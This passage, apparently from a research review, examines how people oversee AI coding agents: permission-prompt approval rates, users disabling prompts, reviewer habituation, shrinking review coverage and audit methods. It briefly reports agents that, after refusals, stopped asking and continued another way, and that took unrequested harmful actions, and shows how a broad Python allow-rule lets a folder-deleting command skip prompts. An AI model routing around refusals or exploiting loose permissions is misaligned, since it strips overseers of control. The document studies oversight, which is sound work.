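Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, link this noise to abandoned work. Among pull requests in which reviewers had commented without formally approving or rejecting, 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. In most of the abandoned AI-only pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained keywords that suggested an important problem. But the researchers didn't check the comments on the AI-only pull requests that merged, which may have been just as noisy. The AI-only pull requests may also have merged less often because people had no interest in those changes and so never joined the review.

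It is sometimes better to hide AI suggestions from reviewers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials at Meta of a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed fix. When both the code's author and the reviewer could see the fix, reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers were checking the AI's code. The slowdown disappeared when the team collapsed the fixes for reviewers and left them open for authors.

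The trials treated the extra time only as a drawback and didn't measure its effect on defects. Some of that time may have been useful for a veto, since reviewers were examining AI-written code before it was merged. Hiding the fix is reasonable if the reviewer sees the code again after the author accepts it. If the author can apply the fix and merge without another review, the process is faster because a check has been removed.

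## Records of approvals in deployed systems

Coding tools and code-hosting sites log approvals as people work. These logs cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the people deciding have a real stake in the result. But researchers didn't plant the faults in these changes, so the logs don't show which decisions were correct.

### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. The company took the high rate as a sign that many people click through without reading. It doesn't say how it calculated either figure or whether the two cover similar users, so part of the increase could come from differences in measurement.

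Very different approvers can all have a 97% approval rate. Each row below shows an invented combination of base rate, catch rate and false alarm rate that produces this approval rate, using the relation from the first section.

| Base rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Unwanted actions approved per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 2.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 3% | 3% | about 10 |
| 4% | 60% | 0.6% | 16 |

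The approver in the second row does no better than someone refusing at random. The approver in the third row is good at telling wanted from unwanted actions but approves a larger number of unwanted actions than the others, because the agent in that row misbehaves more often. Anthropic can't determine from the log alone which row describes its users. The main reason to suspect something like the second row is the company's experiment with 1,053 testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command.

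Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people scrutinize plans more closely than prompts. That may be true, but people also reject plans to improve them, even when they contain no errors. A developer might reject the plan for the retry change to ask for a test or a longer wait between attempts. If every task eventually ended with an approved plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean about 64 rejections per 100 tasks, which could come from 32 tasks with two rejections each and 68 with none.

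Users also see plans before the work starts, often because they wanted to discuss the approach first, whereas refusing a permission prompt may stall an agent that is already working. So the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure a difference in catch rate, but it does show that Claude Code's users will say no in some circumstances. That is a reason to put risky decisions in the plan where possible, so that users see a line such as "this will delete the old invoice folder" while they are still deciding what the agent should do.

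### People who turn the prompts off

Many users have stopped some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command at all. Many more allowed any command that starts a programming-language interpreter, such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing:

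```text
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('../shared/invoices')"
```

This deletes the same invoice folder as the `rm -rf` command in the earlier example. A user who has allowed all `python` commands would never see a prompt for it.

Anthropic reports that 5% of users had rules that allow everything and another 43% had interpreter rules, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Nearly half of active users had effectively removed the limits on shell commands if the figures cover all active users, or about a quarter if they cover only those who wrote a rule. The share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

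These rules differ sharply from the ones people chose in Yan's simulated day, where only 10 of 140 standing rules said "allow". Yan's participants set their rules before seeing any prompts, whereas Claude Code's users could write theirs after weeks of interruptions. People who write a rule to stop an interruption probably make it broad enough to stop the next one too. Yan's idea of offering a narrow rule after repeated approvals, such as one covering a single test script, could help. Claude Code's automated mode instead suspends rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

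62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The 97% covers only the prompts that remained after these choices. Rules should mostly remove routine requests, and the people most tired of prompts should be the most likely to switch them off. Both effects should raise the share of refusals among the remaining prompts, but that share fell. If the two figures are comparable, either the agent's requests improved a lot or people became less willing to refuse them.

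Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. In 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, the AI took an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automated check.

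The comparison favors the automated check but has several weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the system flagged. If it flagged more harmless sessions in automated mode, the rate of serious harm there would look lower. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions triggered an approval prompt. Some may have run under a broad rule, without giving the user a chance to refuse them.

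### Reviewers who see agents' work again and again

Claude Code's figures combine all users, so they can't show whether individuals change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time, using AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that AI agents submitted to fairly popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Over about seven months of 2025, 400 people each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and together wrote 11,429 reviews. The researchers sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into ten equal groups.

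| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The table compares the two extremes. Approval rose by less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second.

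Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% of reviews in January to 41.7% in July. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: habituation, trust that the agents had earned, and a growing workload. They lean towards habituation under a growing workload, mainly because comments declined as approvals rose. The people whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most (the correlation between the two changes was −0.56). In their view, someone who had merely learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it just as thoroughly.

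However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully people inspect changes. People comment mostly when they want something changed, so approvals usually have fewer comments than other reviews. Suppose approvals always averaged 0.2 comments and other reviews 1.3. The rise in approvals would then cut the overall average from 0.99 to 0.83, nearly three-quarters of the recorded fall, even if people read just as carefully. These averages are invented, but some effect of this kind is almost inevitable. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

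The approval rate is the percentage of reviews, not pull requests, that end in approval. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and approves it on the third review, the rate is 33%. If the reviewer comments only once before approving, the rate is 50%, although the pull request is approved in both cases. Part of the observed rise could therefore come from fewer rounds of revision, perhaps because people had learned to give agents clearer instructions.

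The comparison with human-written work doesn't rule out earned trust either. If the agents improved, approval rates should rise only for their work, and all four main agents received updates during the year. Teams may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. If they gave agents more of the easy tasks and left people the harder ones, the approval rates would also have diverged. Yu and colleagues point out that the median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, but a 30-line change can be trivial or very hard to get right.

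The study also fitted a statistical model to each of 343 people to try to separate a reviewer's experience from the passing of time. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. But experience and date rise together for any one person, and the typical reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two with much confidence.

The evidence for the workload explanation is the longer wait before reviews. That wait includes the time a pull request spent in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading it. Reviewers whose waits grew more weren't clearly more likely to increase their approvals.

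Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so they can't say whether the extra approvals were mistakes. The app-store experiment, in which students grew less likely to refuse apps they knew to be risky, makes habituation plausible, but improved agents would explain the GitHub records about as well. To settle this, researchers could take approved pull requests from the first and last tenths of each reviewer's reviews and ask other experts, who don't know which is which, to look for defects. If the later ones have no more defects, the reviewers were right to become less strict.

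### Agents' and people's work in the same projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dataset to compare how people review agents' and humans' pull requests in projects that had both.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Visible human participation in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
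| Only humans took part (share of those reviewed) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Direct human review comments per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The last row is calculated from the published counts and excludes commands to AI agents and other automated tools. People took part in reviews of agents' code and human code about equally often, but they wrote fewer direct comments on the agents' code. Some of the difference may come from human authors answering questions about their own code, since the researchers don't say that they excluded such replies.

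An instruction to an agent can also be a successful veto. A reviewer who notices the missing input check in the retry example might write "@copilot fix the missing input check". Duma and colleagues classified comments with a program that looked for agents' names next to words such as "fix" and "run", so this comment would count as steering rather than direct review. Yet it shows at least as much scrutiny as "looks good to me", which the program counted as direct review.

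In all the popular projects, including those with no human-written pull requests in the dataset, 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review, and 16% had visible human participation. In the projects with both human-written and agent pull requests, the share with visible human participation was 30%, so participation depends heavily on the project. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't identify silent approvals. Some maintainers presumably read the code and merged it without writing anything.

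*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts formal reviews of pull requests by someone other than the author, using the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had such a review, a rate that stayed level from early 2024 onwards. AI-assisted pull requests typically had a lower rate, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it. Among contributors that the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

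A team where most people review AI-made changes normally could therefore still merge a lot of unreviewed code if one or two members produce most of it. A team-wide average would hide this, so it seems better to track review coverage for each person who directs agents.

### Three times as many pull requests

Comparing agents' work with people's also misses any decline that affects both. The clearest example is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

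Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

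Because the total grew so much, the percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Almost all the additional work was approved without comment or went through without a human reviewer. The number of pull requests that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold.

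The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, and the experiments on change size suggest that people catch a smaller share of the defects in larger changes.

He et al. compared pull requests from after the target was set, adjusting for size, author and month. Those with the company's AI label were as likely as others to get a human review, but they drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. By the end, around 90% of pull requests had the label. Reviewers had less attention for all pull requests, labelled or not, so comparing the two groups would not show the decline.

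The volume of code changes has risen elsewhere too. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average human-submitted change at Meta had 105.9% more significant lines than a year earlier and that developers submitted 51% more changes a month, which together imply roughly three times as many lines per developer. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the median pull request grew by 64% across customers of DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work. It also cites research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on code review.

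The broadest evidence on how reviewers respond is less discouraging. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from an engineering analytics company. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, adopting AI agents led to 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests but no statistically significant rise in finished work. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

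The paper's November version covers 655 firms and extends to August 2026. As summarized by Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, it reports these changes after firms adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Duration of active review | +58.5% |
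| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Woodruff, a software developer, had recently claimed that most teams respond to AI by rubber-stamping its code, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff now argues that the gap between pull requests and finished work comes from reviewers catching problems and sending changes back. That probably explains some of the gap, but pull requests can also pile up because nobody has time to review them, or because developers try more ideas and abandon them.

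The average number of comments can rise even as more changes get none, so the longer, more heavily commented reviews in the Harvard economists' data may not contradict the silent approvals at the company with the doubling target. Both apparently happened at that company. In He and colleagues' model, the average number of human comments rose after the target was set, while the share of pull requests with a commented review fell by nearly half. Reviewers may have discussed some changes at length and approved the rest without comment. The average for the Harvard economists' 655 firms could hide the same pattern. Those firms may also have behaved differently, since most presumably had no such target, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than others.

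Firms can't easily add reviewers to catch up. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. New reviewers would need time to develop that familiarity. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also conclude that human bottlenecks weaken the gains from AI before software reaches users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, extra AI work would be useless without matching human work, and at very high values either could replace the other. At 0.25, a firm with far more AI-written code still needs a lot more human effort to get the benefit.

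Chen and Stratton's model projects 57.8% more software output by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% more if it speeds up as fast as coding does, according to Woodruff. This difference creates pressure to make approval faster. A manager can speed up review by making changes easier to understand or by requiring less of the reviewer, and the average time to approval falls either way.

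### Why reverts say little about missed defects

At the company with the doubling target, reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs. If reviewers look at less of the code, more defects should get through, and developers should have to undo more changes. He and colleagues take the lower share of reverts as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that many defects don't lead to reverts.

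A revert rate could stay nearly flat even if reviewers became much worse. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are defective and reviewers catch 50 of them. Developers later revert a tenth of the 50 that get through and another 15 changes for other reasons, which makes 20 reverts. If reviewers then catch only 30 of the defective changes, 70 get through and reverts rise to 22. Missed defects have risen by 40%, but the revert rate has gone only from about 2.0% to 2.2%.

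Silent defects may also go unnoticed for months. When an agent can write a repair in minutes, developers may fix the faulty part of a change rather than revert all of it, so the revert rate could fall for reasons unrelated to quality. He and colleagues checked for this indirectly. They found that developers who opened an AI-labelled pull request were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. The check is rough because they couldn't tell whether those fixes touched the same files.

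In the study, pull requests with the AI label were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means that people seldom used AI to undo changes, or seldom labelled it when they did. The figure doesn't measure how often AI-made changes needed undoing.

Reverts are even harder to interpret when a company routes changes to different reviewers according to risk. RADAR, Meta's automatic review system, reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The merged changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR accepts only changes that look safe. For example, it accepts changes from one type of automated source only if the source has caused no incidents in the previous 60 days.

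RADAR also uses a score that predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident. Adams and colleagues describe a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and so catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% of changes would then cause 40% of the incidents. Their incident rate, relative to that of the flagged changes, would be:

(0.4 / 0.9) / (0.6 / 0.1) = 0.07

So the safer changes would have about one-fourteenth the incident rate of the riskier ones even if the same people reviewed both. The low rates suggest that Meta can identify changes that need little review, but they don't show that automatic review catches more than a person would. ARCTIC's self-reviewed changes, also at Meta, had a higher revert rate than standard ones.

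A fairer test would randomly send some of the changes that qualify for automatic review to people instead. Incidents among such changes are so rare that the test would need a very large sample, but Meta runs up to 25,000 automatic reviews a day and could probably collect enough.

### Auditing a sample of approvals

A company can estimate its reviewers' catch rate from ordinary work by reviewing some changes twice. It would take a random sample of approved changes and have someone else examine them thoroughly, without telling that person how the first reviewer handled them.

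Suppose reviewers approve 970 of 1,000 changes and reject 30, and a second look confirms that 20 of the rejections were right. An audit of 300 approved changes finds 6, or 2%, that the reviewers should have rejected. That implies about 19 unwanted changes among all 970 approvals, so the reviewers caught about 20 of 39 unwanted changes, a catch rate of roughly 51%. Because the audit found only 6, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 74%. The auditors will also miss some unwanted changes, which makes the estimate too high.

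The audit would take about 37 hours for 300 changes, assuming a reading speed of 500 lines an hour and 61 lines per change, the median pull request size in He and colleagues' study. But it would also provide the base rate, which no approval log contains.

It could also help distinguish careless approvals from well-judged ones. If a log shows an approval after 40 seconds with no comment, the reviewer may have been an expert who knew the code well or someone rushing to clear a queue. The experiment on silent defects suggested that counting clicks wouldn't reliably separate the two. An auditor could instead compare defects in quickly and slowly approved changes of similar size and risk. If the quickly approved changes contain no more defects, the reviewers had good reason to be quick.

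## What reviewers report and the rules projects adopt

An audit can show whether quick approvals let more defects through, but not why a reviewer was quick or what would have made the change easier to judge. Reviewers can partly explain both. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they decide on permission prompts. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analyzed what developers had written about reviewing AI-made code. Three other groups, cited earlier for single findings, also asked what reviewers want and complain about.

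| Source | Sample | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 239 practitioners from 31 countries | Emails to developers on public projects, and LinkedIn |
| *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* | 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large company | Mostly the busiest reviewers for the interviews, and a random sample of people who had commented on code for the survey |
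| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviews and 115 survey responses | Professional contacts, Reddit and social media |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 interviews, 12 of them at one company | Contacts and referrals |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads | Web searches and a Reddit archive |

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough*, both by Rahman and colleagues, evidently report the same survey, so they aren't independent evidence. The *Level Up!* survey had a 9% response rate, and three of its four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Agarwal and colleagues counted documents rather than people and used a language model to pick out the claims in them. Vendors or other language models may have written some of those documents. None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch problems.

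### A purpose and proof that the change works

Reviewers want to know what a change is for before they read it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 57% required a clear description before they would start reviewing an AI-written pull request. The most common reason for delaying a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (65%). The researchers also asked what people had started or stopped doing since such pull requests became common. Of the 200 who gave a substantive answer, 119 (59.5%, or about half of all 239 respondents) described asking about the change's purpose, how the author had produced it or who would own it.

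However, a better description doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the *Level Up!* survey, 47% said descriptions lacked needed context less often than before AI-assisted coding, and 20% said more often. Yet 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. Apparently AI tools write fuller descriptions, but a full description no longer shows that the author understands the code. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers have adjusted to this. Of eight review activities, working out the purpose from the description took the most time for human-written changes but ranked only fourth for AI-written ones.

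A statement of purpose would help more with overreach if it also included what should stay the same. In the retry example, the developer could write "retry after network errors; the function accepts the same invoice numbers as before". Deleting the check would then contradict the description, and the reviewer would have a specific claim to compare with the diff.

Reviewers also want evidence that someone has run the change. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass before they started reading, but far fewer would treat the tests as grounds for approval. When Rahman and colleagues asked what most often convinced them that they had checked a change enough, the answers depended on who wrote it:

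| What most often justified approval | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behavior | 41% | 24% |
| The reviewer's own reasoning through critical cases | 29% | 55% |

The same people said they ran or inspected tests more often for AI-written code (65%, against 52% for human-written code). These answers are compatible because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without settling whether to approve it.

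Authorship made the biggest difference for refactoring, meaning edits that reorganize code without changing its behavior. If the tests passed, 52% of respondents would probably accept a human-written refactoring without further explanation, but only 20% would accept an AI-written one. The true gap is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and emphasized a human explanation more. The caution still makes sense, because a refactoring must preserve everything the code does, including behavior the tests don't cover.

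A third of the 171 people who proposed a team rule wanted evidence suited to the type of change. For a database migration, that might be a rollback plan and a report of how the database would run the new query. For the retry change, it could be a log of a request that fails twice and then succeeds, and the result for a malformed invoice number. The invoice result is the useful one here, but the author would have to think of testing that case.

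Reviewers' complaints about missing test evidence predate AI-assisted coding. In the *Level Up!* survey, 40% of respondents encountered the problem at least half the time, but as many said it had become rarer since AI-assisted coding began as said it had become more common.

### Smaller changes and a way through large ones

Oversized changes have become a bigger problem. In the same survey, 47% said the pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time. 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 13% said less often. About half of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would postpone reviewing a very large AI-written pull request if its author hadn't split it up.

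Only 18% of the *Level Up!* respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests above a certain size or complexity, but 11% placed it among their two most helpful strategies, which implies that about six in ten of those familiar with such a rule chose it. Under four in ten of those familiar with a rule that pull requests must be ready before anyone requests a review (for example, with a passing build) chose that one. This comparison is rough, since people who had tried only two strategies had no others to choose from. Like the experiments on change size, it doesn't show where to set the limit.

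When a change has to touch many files, reviewers want help navigating it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues has the agent follow every function call in a large pull request and draw a diagram of how data moves through it. The developer then checks whether the main components are present and correctly connected. Some *Level Up!* interviewees likewise used AI to show how the edits depended on each other. Such diagrams give reviewers a better reading order than alphabetical order, but, like Rasoi's maps, they may leave out a deleted check.

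People who oversee agents on their own machines want a similar overview of what the agents did. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted a lasting log of the agent's activity and 46% wanted to see which files and resources it had accessed. One interviewee imagined a picture of the file system showing "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw". But 42% said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. They would probably do the same with a complete log unless it listed unusual actions first, such as a write outside the project folder.

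### A person who can explain the change

In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 42% of respondents wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code before they reviewed an AI-written pull request. They seemed to want more than a name. When asked which two items would most help them review AI-written code efficiently, 34% chose a statement like "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 16% for human-written code. Only 13% chose a named maintenance owner, about the same share as for human-written code.

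It is reasonable to want authors to understand their AI-made changes, but anyone can tick a box saying they do. A *Level Up!* interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and hearing "AI just did this and I left it like that". An interface could test the author's understanding with a question about a specific edit, such as "Why does this change remove the check on the invoice number?" In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 56% said that if they suspected a newcomer of submitting careless AI-assisted work, they would ask the newcomer to demonstrate understanding before they reviewed it.

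Authors can pass that question to an agent too. Rahman and colleagues argue that good replies to feedback are hard to write without understanding the change. In their survey, 82% of respondents gave such replies a lot of weight when judging a newcomer's AI-written pull request. But *Level Up!* interviewees already complained of authors who just relayed messages between the reviewer and the agent. A short conversation would be harder to fake, though few reviewers have time for one with every contributor. It might be worthwhile for a change to access rights or stored data.

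Reviewers who want a human owner for AI-written code still expect less from talking to that person than from talking to someone who wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues report that, for code with difficult logic, 71% of reviewers said they would ask a human author for clarification, while 50% would ask the person who had prompted an AI.

### What wears reviewers down

Of the 225 people who told Rahman and colleagues how approving AI-written changes differs, 158 (70%) described it as harder. Of those 158, 29% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't, and 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project. The two problems often occur together. One *Level Up!* interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but, as the team noticed only after merging it, would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail.

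Agarwal and colleagues turn this complaint into a testable proposition that clean-looking code makes reviewers read less deeply and so catch less. One of their sources writes that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". They also propose that skepticism compensates for this but slows review. Their model contains 26 factors and 67 relationships like these, all drawn from what people argue online. The model is useful for designing experiments, but its claims may be wrong even when many people repeat them.

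When a pull request doesn't explain its rationale, reviewers have to work out what the author wanted before they can judge whether the code achieves it. This takes time even when the code is fine. A third of *Level Up!* respondents said they spent extra effort on poorly explained pull requests at least half the time. Review was more mentally draining than before AI-assisted coding according to 56% of respondents, while 24% disagreed. Many also resented the imbalance in effort. One person told Rahman and colleagues that it feels unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour."

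Reviewers complain that permission prompts are repetitive. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that agents stop being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the survey respondents, 34% said they had become less careful about prompts over time, and 21% said they approved by default.

Refusing can be frustrating too. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. A person who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object only to reading that file, or to anything that needs the password. Most prompts have one "deny" button for both. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing the action and refusing the approach, which seems worth an extra button for sensitive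 requests.

### Rules on disclosure, ownership and volume

Some projects have turned these wishes into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. So only about 87 of the 1,000 projects required human involvement, and about 60 required contributors to disclose AI use.

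A disclosure rule works only if contributors comply with it, as the Linux kernel's abandoned tag showed. Requiring human involvement partly avoids this problem, because a project can question a contributor even if it can't prove who wrote the code. But the rule needs to specify which person must be involved. Agarwal and colleagues found in GitHub data that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 22%.

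The share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. However, independent review is less common for agents' work than for people's work if the developer who started the agent counts as the author, and more common if that developer counts as a reviewer. A project that wants a second person to check changes should therefore require approval from someone who didn't direct the agent.

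Other rules limit how much work reaches reviewers. Of the 171 people who proposed a team rule to Rahman and colleagues, 30 wanted to limit volume, for example by capping how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open or by requiring contributors to discuss an idea before submitting code. Another 24 wanted to keep AI-written diffs focused. For instance, a project could refuse a broad refactoring until the author splits it into stages.

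A cap on open pull requests ties the flow of new work to the pace of review:

pull requests per day = cap / days each one stays open

If a contributor can have three pull requests open at once and each takes two days to review, they can submit 1.5 a day. If reviewers start finishing each one in half a day, the same cap allows six a day, so hasty approvals bring in more work. The cap also counts pull requests rather than lines, which gives contributors a reason to combine several changes into one. A project with a cap therefore also needs a size limit, or it may end up with fewer but worse pull requests to review.

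Rahman and colleagues also cite a later analysis of 281 policies, in which closing unwanted pull requests was the most common countermeasure. Only 13% of their own survey respondents, however, would close a newcomer's pull request because it looked like unedited AI output. The difference may be because respondents wanted to appear welcoming, or because the projects that write such rules receive the most unwanted submissions. A rule can also be both strict and welcoming if the project closes the pull request with a standard message explaining what evidence would reopen it.

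The most popular strategy among *Level Up!* respondents is to expect authors to review their own pull requests, by hand or with an AI tool, before anyone else does. 41% had used or seen this strategy, and 27% ranked it among their two most helpful. One engineering manager asks everyone to run the team's review agent before submitting, then runs it again to see whether they did. Self-review should remove many ordinary bugs, though not necessarily overreach.

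There is little evidence on what these rules achieve. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer review discussions. The policies may not be the cause, since projects that write them probably pay more attention to review anyway. Rahman and colleagues also cite work by Afroz and others on 294 repositories, where the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% below its estimated level without AI-generated contributions. Reviewers may have rightly rejected more bad work, or defensive rules may have kept out good newcomers. Neither result shows whether a rule raises the catch rate.

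Agarwal and colleagues propose that a rule's effect on waiting time depends on which changes it covers. Reviews should get faster if only risky changes require human approval and slower if every change does. This is plausible but untested, and faster reviews don't help if the rule misclassifies which changes are risky. A project could test this by applying a new rule to a random half of incoming pull requests and auditing a sample from each half.

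### What people say and what they do

Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission prompts, 48% said they read requests carefully. If that were true of approvers in general, and careful reading always exposed a clearly dangerous command, people would catch at least 48% of such commands. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The testers were different people, so the gap proves little, but it suggests that fewer people read carefully than say so, or that careful reading often isn't enough. The answers also depend on the question, as 70% in the same survey said they paid close attention to permissions.

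Reviewers can read every line of a change without fully understanding it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about releasing a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, but admitted to being no judge of Go. This would count as a thorough review in a log or a survey.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found other shortcuts in their interviews. Several developers judged the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. By contrast, only 15% of the respondents in Rahman and colleagues' survey said they would trust AI output with difficult logic if the tests passed. The findings may differ partly because the interviewees were mostly checking work they had requested from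 their own agents, where a shortcut feels safer. It is also easier to choose the responsible answer on a form than when describing recent work in detail.

Stated distrust of AI-written code may not affect decisions much either. In that survey, 65% gave AI-written pull requests less initial trust than human-written ones. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. But Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and others, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect. Developers did accept more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which fits the complaint about faults that are hard to see. The experiment used single revisions with no known author, so it didn't test the ownership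 concerns that reviewers say matter to them.

People's opinions of AI review tools have a similar weakness. Among *Level Up!* respondents, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but 46% worried at least half the time that, after relying on AI, their own review was insufficient. Both can be true if the tool finds bugs that reviewers would have missed, but they also read less themselves. However, developers who started from ChatGPT's review didn't catch more bugs, and confidence was a poor guide to silent defects.

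People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than people who didn't. The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools make the problem worse. But it doesn't support the idea that AI review alone will clear the backlog.

Preferences are also an unsafe basis for choosing an interface. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study preferred the questions that let more flawed work through, and participants in Yan's study felt about as much in control with the weakest protection as with the strongest.

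The findings also depend on whose opinions researchers collect. The *Level Up!* interviewees, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, said that authors now ignored or mishandled their comments more often. In the random survey, more people said this had become rarer (31%) than more common (24%). A tool designed around the interviews would therefore address problems that the average reviewer has less often. That may still be the right choice if a few busy people do most of the reviewing.

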